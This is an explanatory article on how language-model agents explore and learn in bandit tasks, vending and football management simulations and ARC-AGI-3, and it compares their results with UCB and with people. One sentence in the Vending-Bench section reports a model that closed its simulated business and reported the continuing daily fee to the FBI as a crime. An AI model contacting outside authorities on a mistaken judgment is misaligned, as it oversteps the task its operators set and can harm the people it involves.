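The researchers then told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When its calculation was correct, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button its calculation favoured 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.

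The most effective remedy was to have the scaffold make the agent try every button once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently compare options once it had information about all of them. Reinforcement learning also helped. It increased the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points, and adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training increased that share further. However, 50 rounds are too few for a fair test with 20 buttons. The larger models had lower regret than UCB in that setting because UCB spends so many of the rounds exploring.

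Later work also found that models' actions did not match what they wrote. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. How strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how unusual their next choice was or how much it differed from earlier ones. The correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

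*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied single decisions taken from ALFWorld and other environments. At each of 19,663 points, it asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1 chose a correct action 88.4% of the time, and 85% of its errors came at points where it had answered every factual question correctly. That share alone doesn't show a failure to act on knowledge, because GPT-6.1 got all the facts right at 94% of the points and most of its errors were bound to fall there. It chose wrongly about 10% of the time when it had read everything correctly and 30% of the time when it hadn't, so errors were about three times as common after a misreading. The questions may also have omitted a fact that the decision required, in which case correct answers wouldn't show that GPT-6.1 knew enough to choose well.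 Because the study tested decisions in isolation, it can't show whether an agent would have learned from its mistakes.

### Newer models and misleading names

Some models newer than those in the 2024 experiments handle an easy bandit well. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. They reported regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB.

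The researchers then changed the names of the options. In one scenario, the agent recommended clothes to a customer whose tastes and climate it knew, and each item's name suggested how suitable it was. The most suitable-sounding item earned the highest reward in the helpful version and the lowest in the misleading version.

| Agent | Meaningless names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
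| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards in this version had no randomness, so trying each item once would have been enough to find the best one. Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stayed with the item that sounded right but earned the least. In a farming scenario, OLMo's regret was 0.97 when the worst field was named "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert". Gemini's regret there was 0.15, so it was not misled every time.

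The models also explored more when all the rewards were negative. The researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, replacing 75, 50 and 25 with −25, −50 and −75. A bandit algorithm's regret depends only on the differences between rewards, which stayed the same, but the models seem to have treated a positive reward as good enough.

Relying on names is often sensible. An agent that expects to find mugs on shelves wastes less time than one that searches the safe first, and helpful names cut Gemini's regret to less than half of UCB's in the clothing scenario. The agent goes wrong when it fails to revise its expectation after the rewards contradict it. ALFWorld and WebShop seldom test whether an agent can make this revision, because ordinary knowledge about houses and products is usually correct in those benchmarks.

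*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows how an arbitrary first choice can persist. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose between two options, X and Y, that paid equally often. They almost always began with X. At its lowest-randomness setting, Gemini then chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. This wide spread means most runs stayed almost entirely with one option. People averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Staying with one option did no harm here because both paid equally often, but the models also did little re-checking when one option was better.

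The result is similar when the options are other agents. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two others without knowing which was more capable. Language models did not explore as UCB did.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then had to name the one that favoured red. The presses earned nothing, so the player lost nothing by trying a poor option, unlike in a bandit.

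The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of these games. People succeeded in about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well. The researchers calculated how much each player lost by choosing presses poorly and by drawing poor conclusions from them. On average, more reasoning cut the models' loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but their loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses less well than people did.

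These results show that better reasoning about evidence doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about which evidence to collect. They don't settle how the strongest current models explore, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 are well behind those models.

### Reflexion: another attempt with notes

An agent can also learn by trying a whole task again. *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), was an early test of this in ALFWorld. It worked as follows:

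1. A ReAct agent attempts a household game.
2. If it fails, repeats itself or takes more than 30 actions, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
3. The scaffold adds the note to the prompt for another attempt at the same game, keeping at most the last three notes.

After 12 rounds of attempts, the agent had completed 130 of the 134 games in unseen rooms. Some of that success comes from having more attempts, so Shinn and colleagues also let the agent retry without notes. That version stopped improving after about six or seven rounds, having completed far fewer games than the version with notes.

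The notes clearly helped, but the agent faced the same room each time, with the objects in the same places. A note that the mug was on desk 1 would solve that game but wouldn't help in any other, so the 97% isn't comparable with a success rate for first attempts. A better test of general learning is to have the agent write notes on some games and use them in others, as Zhu, Hu and colleagues later did with GPT-4.1 mini.

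Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop and stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving. They concluded that Reflexion could not solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. After an agent writes down that its search failed, it still has to think of a substantially different search.

### A vending machine and a football club

In a bandit, a bad choice affects only the current round, but a business that spends its money on the wrong stock has less to spend next month. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how an agent handles these lasting effects by having it run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine and set prices over up to 2,000 messages. Its score is its final net worth, including cash and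 unsold products.

Results varied widely between runs. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Its best run alone would have made it look like a competent manager. The one person who tried the task made $844. Failures typically began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then escalated. In one run, the model decided to close the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

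*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer simulation, in which the agent runs a football club for 20 seasons. It buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and picks the team. The simulation stops for decisions about 340 to 400 times. Each stop opens a new conversation, and the only plans the agent can carry forward are those it has written in a notebook. It never sees the players' true ability, only estimates from scouts, each with a permanent bias.

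A fixed program calculates the score, which for a completed run with a positive result is

S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 sign(V) ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80).

H counts honours, with 100 points for a league title. V is the real change in the club's worth, and M is the value of its squad near the end, both in millions. The logarithms make each further success count for less. A first title adds about 17.7 points to the score, and an eleventh adds 1.6. If the club's board fires the manager and the run ends early, a positive score shrinks sharply.

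Wang and colleagues ran 15 models three times each, in a different simulated world each time. For comparison, they wrote a simple management script and an "oracle" script with access to the hidden information.

| Manager | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle script | 95.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 2.5 |
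| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 22.7 |
| Simple script | 17.1 | 12.3 |

Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K2.6 is less than one standard error, so three runs are too few to establish which is better. Four models had scores that differed by more than 20 points between their own runs. Six people who had never seen the simulation also played once each. Four of them permanently lost their jobs, and the best scored 74.6.

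The length of the simulation affected how the models ranked. In one of the three worlds, the ranking after five seasons had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, and the model that led after both five and ten seasons finished twelfth. A shorter test would have favoured models that did well early but left the club in a weak position.

A high score could come from good planning without any learning, so Wang and colleagues also examined particular habits. The clearest test of learning is the transfer market, where each selling club has a hidden minimum price. The oracle needs one offer per player. The typical model needed 30, the best needed 9, and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73. Wang and colleagues concluded that no model had learned the true prices, even after hundreds of rejections. Each rejection also raises the hidden price, which makes the task harder. These figures cover whole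 runs, and comparing the first seasons with the last would measure learning more directly.

The notebooks contain another case of an agent not following its own advice. In a second version of the test, where all 15 models compete in one league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on good players. It wrote much the same in year 19 and finished with about 2,100 million unspent. Under competition, Kimi K2.6 fell from second place to ninth, and ten models won the title at least once. Claude Fable 5 again had the highest score, but Wang and colleagues ran this league only once.

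### Games without instructions

Unlike in the two simulations, the agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out its goal. It sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but it gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new rules to those the agent has already discovered. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so trying everything at random lowers the score.

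A good player therefore has to experiment without wasting actions. It might press a key to see which shape moves, guess that the shape should reach a certain square, then test the guess and replace it if it is wrong. Knowledge of other games helps, but the player cannot simply recall the rules.

When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, less than the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

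The standard scores are the ones to compare with those from March, and they still rose from almost zero to more than 70% in eight months. The adapted score shows that, with the right support, a current model can learn the rules of every game in the test. The gap of about 30 points between the standard and adapted scores fits the earlier finding that preserving a model's reasoning between moves greatly improves its play. An agent's notebook entries matter for a similar reason in the football simulation.

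The bandit experiments test how an agent handles noisy rewards, which ARC-AGI-3 mostly does not. In a puzzle game, pressing the same key in the same situation normally has the same effect, so one well-chosen experiment can settle a question. In a bandit problem where the options give a reward 60% and 40% of the time, the agent has to stay uncertain for dozens of rounds and keep checking an option that looks worse. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that it can discover rules, but weaker evidence that it would handle noisy rewards well.

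### Which test fits "online decision making"?

All of these tests involve online decision making in the broad sense that Yang and colleagues used in 2023. Only the bandit tests closely fit the stricter meaning from learning theory, where regret is the measure of success. They also have the clearest scoring, because the tester knows the best option and can calculate exactly how much reward the agent lost with each mistake.

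Bandit problems leave out most of what makes an agent useful, and for a choice as simple as picking one of five buttons, UCB does better than a language model with very little computation. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes a test closer to real work. The agent repeatedly sets a product's price and three of its attributes, and learns only whether it won the sale. Bandit algorithms face the same choices, so we can compare how quickly each adapts in stable conditions and after sudden changes.

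The football simulation is the most realistic of the tests, but its score is the hardest to interpret. Nobody knows the best possible way to run the club, so regret can't be calculated exactly. The oracle's lead over the best model, about 4.6 points, is a rough substitute, but it includes losses from both missing information and bad decisions.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best test for an agent like Auto-GPT. Its games require the agent to act, observe, revise its ideas and use them in later levels, so an agent that learned nothing would complete few levels. However, the games are puzzles with little randomness and no customers. A better way to test whether a shopping agent learns would be to give it a hundred requests from the same customer, let it keep its notes, and compare its last twenty purchases with its first twenty.
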